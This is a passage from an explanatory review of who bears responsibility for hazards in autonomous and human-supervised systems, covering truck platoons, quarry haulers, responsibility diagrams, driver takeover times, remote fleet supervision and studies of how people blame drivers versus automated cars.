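In a quarry, one organisation can usually order the haulers to stop, but trucks that meet on a public road may have different manufacturers, owners and destinations. *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to Perform Hazard Analysis* (Kihlström, Hause and Fröberg, 2023) examines trucks that form a platoon, a convoy in which they follow one another very closely under the control of the leading truck. The close spacing saves fuel and road space. The trucks join voluntarily, as in a collaborative system of systems, but follow the leader's instructions while they are members.

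Kihlström and colleagues leave faults in individual trucks to the manufacturers' analyses and look for hazards that come from platooning itself. They model the trucks' messages and states and search these for dangerous situations, such as a truck joining or leaving the platoon or a car cutting in.

A platoon of trucks can separate on a hill. A powerful truck climbing at 25 m/s covers a 200 m slope in 8 seconds. A weaker truck behind it that can only reach 20 m/s covers 160 m in that time, so the gap between them grows by 40 m. A car can enter the gap, and the leader may lose control of the rear of the platoon. This can happen when both trucks are working normally, and the weaker truck would be no danger on the same hill by itself.

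The leader is then supposed to close the gap, split the platoon or dissolve some or all of it. The leader also has to judge beforehand how much distance a new truck needs, based on that truck's length, weight, engine power and braking distance. If this information is wrong, the truck may follow too closely. The truck's adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a longer distance, would have to be off during platooning, so joining a platoon removes one of the truck's own safeguards.

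The platoon study has similar limits to the quarry studies. It examines a model, so it can show that a gap could form but not how often drivers would enter it or how well a leader would respond. It does cover cooperation between owners who answer to no common authority, which the quarry studies largely leave out.

### Who owns an emergent hazard

Owning a hazard here means having the duty to look for it, decide what to do about it and check that the remedy keeps working. This is role responsibility, which does not determine who pays after an accident.

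If there is an integrator, it should be responsible for the emergent hazards, because it chose the combination and is the only party that can see that 16 m of braking and a 1 s delay do not fit into a 20 m zone. The suppliers remain responsible for the hazards of their own products. They must also give the integrator accurate figures and warn it before an update changes them. The integrator of an acknowledged system has the same duty to look for hazards but less power to remove them, so it needs the right to suspend joint operation when an owner refuses a change.

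It can be unclear who the integrator is. A quarry company might buy haulers from one manufacturer and a fleet server from another, and hire a contractor who brings a wheel loader. Each supplier could reasonably assume that someone else has analysed the combination. The contracts should name the integrator before work starts. If they don't name one, the quarry company is the natural candidate, because it decides which machines enter the site and how they work together.

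Without an integrator, several parties have to divide the duties. For platoons, Kihlström and colleagues want detailed common standards, inspections to ensure that trucks report correct data, and a lead truck that monitors the others. They also suggest that a regional body may be needed to govern platoons, but leave its role for later work. Until such a body exists, much of the burden falls on the lead truck and its driver. They expect the driver will need help from AI to decide which trucks may join. A driver who cannot check another truck's brakes should not be responsible for the hazard that they are worse than reported, because that would make the driver a liability sink.

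In a virtual system of systems, such as driverless cars from rival companies, nobody is responsible for the interaction between systems unless a public authority assigns that responsibility. Each manufacturer is responsible for how its own car responds to others, but two reasonable responses can still conflict. In the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, an air traffic controller and an onboard warning system gave one crew opposite instructions. Under the UN rules of June 2026, each manufacturer monitors its own vehicles, so a hazard that arises only between two companies' cars may go unnoticed unless an authority compares their reports.

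## Analytical models of who is responsible

The quarry studies looked for hazards mainly in machines and the messages between them. A missing or impossible duty can be just as dangerous, and engineers can check for these problems before anyone starts work. Researchers at the University of York have developed diagrams for this purpose and want developers to include them as evidence in the safety case.

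The diagrams build on the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", in which "responsible" can refer to role, causal, moral or legal responsibility. To complete the sentence, a team has to replace a broad statement such as "The quarry company is responsible for safety" with several specific ones, for example that the site manager has the duty to enter repairs on the fleet server's map. A reviewer can then check whether the site manager knows about this duty and has time for it.

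### Actors, occurrences, resources and relations

Porter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of actor: AI-based systems, individual people and institutions. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, such as a collision. They mark the decisions, actions and omissions of AI-based systems with an asterisk. In the near miss at the quarry, the detector's failure to report the crouching worker is an omission*, and the site manager's failure to update the map is an omission. An analyst who traces an accident to an occurrence with an asterisk has to look further, to whoever built, bought or maintained the machine, because the machine itself cannot be morally or legally responsible. If the analyst can't tell from the records which employee made a decision, they can name the institution for the time being.

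Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, add resources, things that one actor produces and another uses, such as a map, a warning or a set of training images. Each line between elements has one of four meanings: an actor is responsible for something in a stated sense, uses something, is subordinate to someone, or has a looser association with something. Resources can connect people who never meet. For example, someone who labels training images in an office affects the supervisor at the quarry through the data set, the detector trained on it and the detector's warnings.

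The analyst also needs rules for when each sense applies. Porter and colleagues consider an actor morally responsible for an outcome if the actor helped to cause it, could in practice have acted otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. To be blameworthy, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care others could expect. For legal liability, they focus on negligence, where a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm the duty was meant to prevent.

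Ryan and colleagues use a milder version of moral responsibility, which they call answerability. An answerable person owes others a justification, and whether they deserve blame depends on how good it is. Ryan and colleagues prefer this because fear of blame discourages people from reporting problems, and safety engineering relies on those reports.

### Finding missing and conflicting duties

In *What's my role?*, an earlier version of the work, Ryan and colleagues describe how a team of engineers, lawyers and users can build and check a diagram:

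1. List the people, institutions and AI-based systems involved in operation and development.
2. List the tasks, legal duties and resources on which safe operation depends.
3. Work back to the development tasks that produce those resources.
4. Draw the relations between all these elements.
5. Go through the diagram with guidewords and work out how each possible failure would affect safety.
6. Add, move or clarify duties, and check the diagram again.

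The guidewords resemble those of HAZOP, but they apply to duties. The table adds invented examples from the quarry.

| Guideword | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has the duty to enter repairs on the server's map |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The site manager and a contractor both edit the map, and one deletes the other's entry |
| Misassigned | The supervisor has to approve detector updates but cannot interpret the test results |
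| Overloaded | One supervisor watches six haulers |
| Insufficient | The developer tests the detector only with people who are standing |
| Late | The site manager enters a repair after the crew has started work |

The team still has to judge how serious each problem is, and a simple calculation can help. Suppose that each hauler needs the supervisor's full attention for 3 minutes in every hour, or 5% of the time, and that these needs arise independently. When one hauler needs help, the probability that at least one of the other five needs it too is

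1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The supervisor therefore faces competing demands in nearly a quarter of cases. With two haulers, the figure would be 5%. Both figures would be too low if a network failure stopped all six haulers at once, because the haulers' needs would no longer be independent.

The analyst then draws a second diagram for each failure that includes its consequences. If an actor has not fulfilled a duty, its role responsibility may become causal responsibility and, for a person or an institution, perhaps also moral or legal responsibility. If an actor did the job properly, its responsibility may stay the same even if the outcome was bad. By comparing the two diagrams while the design can still be changed, the team can notice that responsibility for several companies' failures falls on the supervisor.

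### The limits of a task-assignment matrix

Project managers often record duties in a RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) matrix. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes a version with a column for each party and a row for each scenario. In the row for track repairs, the site manager might be marked responsible, the quarry company accountable and the supervisor informed.

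Ryan and colleagues consider such matrices inadequate for the complex supply chains of machine learning, for systems without an end user, and for establishing legal liability. The row for track repairs, for instance, omits the fleet server, which uses the map to send haulers on their missions. A manager who read only the matrix might mistake a late entry for a clerical error, when it could send a hauler into the repair crew. The letters are also ambiguous. "Accountable" could mean owing an explanation or having to pay compensation. "Responsible" covers only the task, so the matrix does not record who caused what.

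A matrix is quick to fill in and familiar to most companies, so it is a reasonable way to make a first list of duties. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* combines the matrix's role-based attribution with attribution based on causes.

### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues demonstrate their method on a fictitious accident. A remote operator on shore is steering an uncrewed cargo ship and notices that the ship is on course to hit a conventional crewed vessel. The connection fails before the operator can send a command. The ship detects this and switches to autonomous operation. Its collision-avoidance system combines cameras, lidar, radar and echo sounders, but it is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because of poor maintenance. The learned component fails to classify the other vessel in time, so the ship does not change course.

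The other crew expect the ship to follow the international collision regulations. Their tracking system shows the ship's position, course and speed, but not its planned movements. By the time they realise it will not turn, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

The analysis starts with causal responsibility. On the remote-control pathway, the lost connection prevents the operator from sending a command. On the autonomous pathway, the dirty cameras contribute to the failed classification and so to the ship's failure to change course. The manufacturer's earlier decision that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install is another cause. The collision happens only because both pathways fail, and the diagram does not rank the causes. Heavy rain can degrade both camera images and some radio links, so a real ship's autonomous fallback could be least reliable just when the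 operator loses contact.

In the example, the communications provider, the operator, the shipowner, the ship's manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer and the developer of the collision-avoidance system all have role responsibility in the form of legal duties. The collision-avoidance system has only a task. The operator has a duty to steer clear of other vessels but can fulfil it only while the connection works.

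The engineers' duties are harder to define, because a learned component will inevitably misclassify some obstacles. Porter and colleagues do not settle when the engineers have done enough. A regulator could help by stating how much uncertainty it accepts. Otherwise, a court may have to decide this after people have died.

Liability requires more than a legal duty. The families' lawyers would ask whether the owner arranged adequate inspections, whether the manufacturer gave proper maintenance instructions, and whether the sensor manufacturer allowed for salt water. They could also ask whether the developer made a mistake with the classifier, but tracing the classifier's error to one company's conduct could be extremely complicated. Porter and colleagues therefore expect a claimant to be tempted to sue over the cameras. In their example, a claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds, either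 for negligence or under product liability law. Ease of proof can thus determine who pays, even if another party contributed more to the accident.

To assess moral responsibility, the analyst considers what each actor could control and foresee. The operator is not morally responsible for the missing command, because sending it was impossible. But if the operator could have raised an alarm with the other crew, the analyst adds the failure to do so to the diagram, and the operator may have to answer for it. The owner could have had the lenses cleaned and could have foreseen the danger of leaving them dirty. The manufacturer's responsibility depends on whether it could have foreseen that the classifier's weaknesses were serious enough to cause a fatal collision. Its safety case and test records would be the obvious evidence to check.

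Porter and colleagues invented the accident, so they could state who had which duty and why the ship failed to turn. A real investigator would have to find this out, possibly from incomplete logs. To keep the diagrams readable, Porter and colleagues also left out regulators and certification bodies, one of which might have approved the ship for autonomous operation.

### A second opinion for diabetes patients

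Ryan and colleagues apply their method to a real tool that is still under development, so they have to look for failures that have not happened yet. The tool predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related illness, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. Clinicians are meant to use it as a second opinion during a consultation. It does not recommend treatments, but a wrong prediction could leave a patient untreated or lead to unnecessary treatment.

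The analysis showed that nobody had a duty to collect good training data, because the developers trained the tool on records that clinics had kept for years as part of ordinary care. The database contains about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of the data is missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. The tool may therefore make more mistakes with more deprived patients. One clinic forgetting to record a blood test has almost no effect on this risk, but thousands of such omissions can increase it.

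Ryan and colleagues add a task called "compensation for bias" and assign it to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values. The developer is then answerable for the result, but can justify some remaining bias by showing that the team reduced it as far as possible and disclosed what was left.

This reallocation is sensible because a clinician cannot repair a database during a consultation, but it probably solves only a small part of the problem. Allowing for the missing data, less deprived patients contribute about 20 × 0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 22 times as many usable values. Filling every gap would reduce the ratio only to 20. The developer needs more records from deprived patients, and there is still no one responsible for collecting them.

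Many of the other remedies fall to the clinician. Ryan and colleagues published an extract from their earlier analysis that lists seven possible failures. For two, the remedy is to assess the quality of the software tools or the training data. For four others, it includes giving priority to clinical expertise, sometimes together with more discussion with the patient or later checks on the patient's progress. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that this could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations, and that the tool may increase the clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it as intended.

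Clinicians are also supposed to consult the tool's explanations, which show which measurements, such as body mass index, most influenced a prediction. But the same extract lists uninformative explanations as a possible failure. A measurement can have a similar influence whether the tool predicts a high or a low risk.

The method therefore did more to expose the clinician's burden than to remove it. In the later version, the clinician can still become a liability sink if a biased prediction contributes to the wrong treatment. But the clinician now knows which patients the tool may work poorly for and has a documented reason to disagree with it.

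### Anomalies that start in the machine or with the supervisor

The same analysis applies to two accidents in the quarry. In the first, the detector fails to report a worker although the hauler is within its operating domain, and the supervisor receives no warning. In the second, the hauler correctly stops for a worker, but the supervisor takes this for a false alarm and orders it to continue. The table assumes that the hauler injures the worker, because legal liability normally requires some harm.

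| Sense | The detector misses the worker | The supervisor overrides a correct stop | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The detector; those who trained, installed or maintained it | The supervisor; perhaps the designer of a misleading display | Sensor data, software version, machine outputs and human commands, all with times |
| Role | The developer, integrator and maintenance team | The supervisor; the quarry company, for training and workload | Safety case, contracts, site procedures, staff rosters |
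| Moral | Anyone who could have foreseen and prevented the miss, such as a manager who ignored test results | The supervisor, if there was enough time and information to decide well; managers who made this unlikely | Earlier warnings, test reports, what the screen displayed, the time available |
| Legal | The manufacturer or quarry company, but never the hauler | The supervisor, the quarry company as employer, or the manufacturer if the display was defective | Proof of the elements that local law requires, such as a breach of duty or a defect |

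Much of this evidence exists only if someone planned to record it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, recommends an event record that links the software version to what the machine perceived, decided and did. The record should also include safety settings, human interventions, and the update, maintenance and cybersecurity history. If the quarry's log contained the hauler's movements but not the supervisor's commands, an investigator might not be able to tell the two accidents apart.

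Some anomalies are hard to assign to either column. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, lists as an open question who is responsible when it is unclear whether the human, the machine or both were at fault. It notes that an autonomous system can cause faults by giving its operator wrong, insufficient or late feedback. If the hauler had stopped for 50 false alarms that week, the supervisor's decision to override the next stop would be partly a result of the detector's poor performance, even though the detector worked correctly that time.

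### Gaps, many hands and misplaced blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the responsibility gap into the debate about learning machines in 2004. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers and users of a machine that learns may not meet this condition, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible instead.

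Some philosophers trace responsibility to those who chose to take the risk. A company that releases a detector knows that it will sometimes miss people, even if it cannot foresee which ones, and can be answerable for releasing it. This argument is convincing for the quarry hauler, but less convincing for a kind of failure that no competent developer had reason to expect.

The problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, does not depend on machine learning. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control or knowledge to be held responsible, because several people may have had enough of both but their contributions are hard to separate. Ryan and colleagues report that Thompson later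 used the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010 as examples. He proposed bodies with a duty of oversight and recommended giving conflicting duties to different parties. In the quarry, separating duties could mean that the manager who sets production targets does not also decide how many haulers one supervisor watches.

When responsibility is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, because an operator can absorb the blame for the failure of a wider system as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Tom Lawton and colleagues coined the related term "liability sink" to describe the legal position of clinicians, who could be liable whether they follow bad advice from an AI tool or ignore good advice. Blame and legal liability can also occur separately. A supervisor might be blamed in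 the newspapers while the employer's insurance pays all the compensation, or might lose in court despite being considered blameless by everyone.

Porter and colleagues mention a proposal that health services should use only tools that present information, without direct recommendations, until product liability law has changed. The diabetes tool does not recommend treatment, but a clinician who reads "high risk" may still find it hard to do nothing. Porter and colleagues stress that the nearest person sometimes deserves part of the blame. A supervisor who was watching a film when the hauler raised an alarm would be at fault, but the company might be too if it knew about this habit and did nothing.

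Munch and colleagues welcome some responsibility gaps, while Ryan and colleagues want to reduce them so that organisations can learn. The two positions are closer than they seem if one separates answerability from blame. The detector's developer can explain why it missed a crouching worker, and improve its tests, without punishing an engineer who took reasonable care. Nobody would be blamed, which is much of what Munch and colleagues want, and the organisation could still learn from the explanation.

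The two may be difficult to keep apart in practice, because a safety case that names the person answerable for each risk is as useful to a lawyer looking for someone to sue as it is to engineers who want to learn from an accident. Companies whose machines can kill people may be reluctant to draw frank responsibility diagrams, just as SMIRK's industrial partners were reluctant to be named.

### A formal division of duties between pilot and machine

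Reviewers have to read York's diagrams to find the conflicts in them, but if engineers write duties in a logical language, a program can check them. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) did this for urban air mobility (short passenger flights within cities) in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. Their simulated aircraft has a human pilot and a software copilot.

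The study covers two emergencies in which a copilot assists the pilot, who always makes the final decision. In the first, tall buildings make satellite positioning unreliable. The copilot compares the satellite position with those from a lidar and an inertial sensor and warns the pilot about the discrepancy. The pilot can agree or disagree. In the second, the pilot notices a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing, and the copilot suggests other places to land.

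The researchers wrote each side's duties as guarantees. The pilot must answer every warning about a sensor. The copilot must keep the current sensor unless a reliable alternative is available and the pilot agrees that the current one is unreliable. The researchers then used a program to prove what follows if both keep their guarantees. For example, if the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, at least one of three things must be true: the pilot rejected the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or there was no reliable alternative a moment earlier. An investigator could start from this list, in which only the first item involves a decision by the pilot.

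This proof concerns a model of the team, so the researchers also translated the copilot's actual rules into a form that a second program could check. They found nine errors across the whole process: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. In one design error, the copilot did not respond when the pilot agreed or disagreed, because another program was handling the answer. In another, the copilot recommended a replacement sensor without first checking that it was reliable, although its requirements included this check. Both errors are gaps in the division of duties that a reviewer could easily miss in a diagram.

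The checks themselves can be wrong. One incorrectly declared variable caused the program to confirm properties it should have rejected. The researchers noticed and corrected the error, but a less careful team might have accepted the result as proof.

The main limitation is that the proofs assume both sides fulfil their duties. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left for future work what happens if a busy pilot answers a warning late or not at all, or if the copilot's hardware fails. They also did not cover a copilot that learns. The study can therefore help to design a good division of duties, but it is of little use in deciding who is responsible when one side departs from it.

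A team can get into danger even when every member fulfils their duties. If the pilot wrongly rejects a correct warning, the copilot has to keep using the unreliable sensor. The pilot has answered as required and the copilot has obeyed, so neither has broken a guarantee. Whether the pilot deserves blame depends on factors outside the model, such as how many false warnings came before and how much time the pilot had to think.

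### Few trials and no measure of blame

Researchers have tried these methods on very few cases. The York group has applied its diagrams to the fictitious ship, the diabetes tool and the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. Ryan and colleagues report positive comments from experts but have not yet run a formal study with safety engineers in industry or a trial on a real safety case. A particularly useful study would give the same system to several independent teams and compare the missing duties they find.

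Different teams might well disagree about some classifications, because these require judgement. Ryan and colleagues changed how they treated the inadequate risk analysis that the company did before the Tempe crash. They first recorded only a causal link, because pressure on staff may have made the inadequacy involuntary. Later they held the company answerable and treated the pressure as a possible justification for individuals. They want to develop clearer criteria for when an actor is answerable and when it is only a cause.

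The diagrams also do not determine how much blame each actor deserves. The shipowner and the ship's manufacturer may both meet the conditions for moral responsibility, but the diagram gives no basis for splitting the blame 70–30 rather than 30–70. Philosophers have proposed several measures of causal contribution but do not agree on one. Even an agreed measure would not be enough, because someone who contributes a lot may deserve little blame. A supervisor who reacts late at the end of a 14-hour shift may contribute more directly to a collision than the manager who wrote the roster, yet be much less to blame.

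## Experiments on supervisors and on blame

Engineers who give a supervisor the duty to intervene assume that a person can do it. Anyone who assigns fault by what each party contributed may also assume that other people do the same. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with drivers in simulators and with members of the public who read about invented accidents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

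The classic argument against relying on a supervisor comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever is too hard to automate. The operator's remaining tasks are usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

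Taking over control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. But takeovers happen mainly when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which a supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture.

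Bainbridge cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump. She concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. It may also be impossible for a person to check the computer's decisions if the company installed it because it can decide faster and use more information than a person can.

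Bainbridge proposes specific remedies but does not estimate how often supervisors fail. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. A failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, and nobody should build a plant without a reliable one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, operators can practise a few responses in a simulator until these become routine. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. In the quarry, a hauler driving towards a person is a fast failure, while a hauler stuck in a ditch leaves time to think.

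### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The car then issues a warning or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure the time until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. The average take-over time across 520 sets of conditions was 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual sets ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

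Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what speeds people up or slows them down:

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s (five or fewer studies) |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
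| Takeover warning, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning only | −1.41 s (five or fewer studies) |

People do not always respond as fast as they can. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants little reason to hurry. Some effects are also uncertain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that warnings reduce takeover time by 64.7%, far more than a reduction of 0.58 seconds from two or three seconds. It also associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found longer ones.

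An average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety case. Two of the researchers point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well. Suppose that takeover times in one situation average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long upper tail typical of reaction times. One person in 100 would then need more than 5.8 seconds. A hauler at 6 m/s travels 35 m in that time and another 9 m while braking, but in the earlier example its detector recognised people in dust only from 12 m away. Even a supervisor who took the average time would be too late, because the hauler would travel 16 m before the brakes came on.

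The experiments may also make supervisors look faster than they would be at work. Participants received a takeover request in 486 of the 520 sets of conditions, but a hauler would not issue one for a crouching worker its detector had missed. Participants know they are in an experiment and can expect something to happen, while a real supervisor may not have intervened for weeks. The one-second improvement at the second takeover suggests that recent practice helps.

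Simulator results could be wrong in the other direction, because participants can't get hurt and may make less effort than they would on a road. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and realistic simulators. This is only mildly reassuring, since just five of the 129 studies used real cars.

### Remote supervision of several vehicles

A remote supervisor also has to work out which vehicle needs help and what is happening around it. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, describes this awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. As a fleet grows, operators have to divide their attention between individual drones and the mission as a whole. Many control stations make this harder by spreading the information across separate camera feeds, data panels and maps.

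In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how well one person handles requests for help from several cars. They recruited 23 people aged 18 to 28 with no expertise in remote control and had them guide simulated cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars requested help at the same time, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Depending on the trial, they drew a path with the mouse, clicked a series of points or chose from paths that the software suggested. The cars braked and avoided collisions on their own.

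As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. The controls made a similar difference. Workload averaged 6.1 when participants chose a suggested path and 9.7 when they drew one. Drawing also led to the most missed requests, especially with four cars. A company could therefore reduce supervisors' workload by improving the controls, although suggested paths help only if the car can still work out a sensible route.

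The participants were novices, so trained operators would probably do better, but Colley and colleagues left out network delay, which would make the task harder. They also cite an earlier project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events. Those participants wanted a full view around the truck and were unsure when it could drive itself again.

Warnings that supervisors can feel may also help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people monitor autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Signals that participants could feel, with or without a visual display, improved their awareness compared with a visual display alone and did not increase their workload. However, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and a supervisor who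 feels well informed can still miss a hazard.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers use a figure called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can control:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle runs unaided ÷ time per intervention) + 1

If each vehicle runs for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, a supervisor can help 20 others while one runs, for an estimated total of 21 vehicles.

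This works only if the vehicles call for help one at a time. With 21 vehicles the supervisor is always busy, so any irregularity in the timing of calls creates a queue. If 20 vehicles call at once and each call takes 30 seconds, the supervisor resolves the last one only after 10 minutes. Vehicles that share a network, a map or the same weather can easily call at the same time, as driverless taxis did during a power outage in San Francisco.

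The result also depends on what counts as an intervention. If the supervisor needs another 30 seconds to understand each new situation, the estimate falls from 21 vehicles to 11. In the quarry, where each hauler needed attention for 3 minutes in every hour, the formula gives a maximum of 57 ÷ 3 + 1 = 20 haulers. By the earlier calculation, when a supervisor was helping one of six haulers, there was a 23% chance that another needed help too. With 20 haulers, the chance would be 62%.

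It is safer to calculate the number of supervisors from how long a vehicle can wait. If a stopped car may block a lane for at most 2 minutes and each call takes 30 seconds, one person can resolve four simultaneous calls, so 20 simultaneous calls require five people. Even four calls per person may be too many, since participants in the roadworks experiment had the same 2 minutes for four cars and missed some requests.

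Giving a supervisor fewer vehicles can fix overload but cause boredom, and giving them more can do the reverse. The supervisor of a single hauler would have nothing to do for 57 minutes of every hour, and Mackworth's results suggest that they would soon stop watching effectively.

### Blame when the driver and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) studied how people judge such failures. Participants in the United States read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct mistakes, and each could be a human or a machine. In some versions, the main driver drove correctly and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.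 Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average ratings. In the first study, when the machine wrongly swerved, it scored 84 and the human 19. When the human wrongly swerved, the human scored 87 and the machine 16.

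When both made mistakes, participants in all five studies blamed the human more:

| Study | Material | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short description | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | Short description | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 | Choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | Imitation news article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | Same article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

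The direction of the effect is consistent across the studies, but its size varies. Studies 4 and 5 used the same material, yet the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6 when the researchers replaced volunteers from an online work platform with a representative sample. The result of Study 3 also depends on the analysis. The 2018 version included ratings of the car's programmer and reported no effect, while the published version reported an effect after leaving those ratings out.

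In the first study, participants seem to have blamed a machine less when it shared the driving with a human, without blaming the human much more. When two humans shared the driving and both failed, their average blame ratings were about 74 each. A human paired with a machine received a similar rating, 73 as the second driver and 78 as the main driver. Two machines that both failed were rated about 68 each, but a machine paired with a human was rated only 57 as the main driver and 53 as the second. These averages do not support the idea that the human absorbs the machine's share of the blame, as a liability sink would. Blaming the machine less could still benefit a manufacturer, and Awad and Levine worry that juries would put too little pressure on companies to improve their cars.

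### Blame for a crash that the driver could hardly avoid

A supervisor may fail because the task was impossible. For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of 238. In every scenario, a car that had been driving itself for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to. Depending on the scenario, the driver had been attentive, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

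Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but they still held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. In the researchers' model, the vehicle's responsibility rating was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below.

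Many participants explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have done so. This judgement concerns role responsibility and does not address whether the role was achievable. Most participants had little or no experience of partly automated cars, and the researchers did not tell them how poorly people supervise automation, so it is unknown whether this information would have changed their answers. The published description of the long daydream also says that it lasted "a few seconds", which weakens the comparison of short and long distractions.

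People can be blamed even when they have no control. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu compared how participants in China and South Korea judged accidents with fully driverless cars. They found that people hold occupants responsible because they expect them to foresee the consequences of using such a car, not because they think the occupants control it. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, the occupant of a fully automated car scored about 30 out of 100 despite having made no driving decision.

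### Contrary results

Other experiments found that people blame machines more than humans. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes research led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University in China. Participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused a crash than they assigned when a human driver caused one. They also judged the crash more severe and thought the victim should receive more compensation. This conflicts with Awad and Levine, who found no reliable difference between humans and machines when only one of them made a mistake.

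In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people treated humans and machines equally when assigning blame. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used examples from driving, medicine and the military in which the human and the machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever broke a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Awad and Levine's finding that people blame machines less may therefore depend on the human's role as a supervisor or partner, although nobody has tested this directly by changing only the role.

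How people describe a machine may also affect who gets blamed for an accident. According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019), researchers showed 164 people several workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. Participants usually blamed the human if they believed the human was operating the robot, and tended to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous. A quarry company that calls its haulers "supervised" might therefore direct blame towards the supervisor, even if the supervisor can do little to prevent an accident.

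All these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions that state who did what. After a real accident, the facts are often in dispute, and people hear emotional details and other people's opinions. Jurors also hear expert witnesses, receive legal instructions and discuss the case. Awad and Levine note that their results are consistent with the attention the press gave the human drivers after two fatal crashes, including the one in Tempe, but two crashes are too few to confirm a general pattern. The vignettes are better evidence of people's first reactions than of how a court would divide liability.

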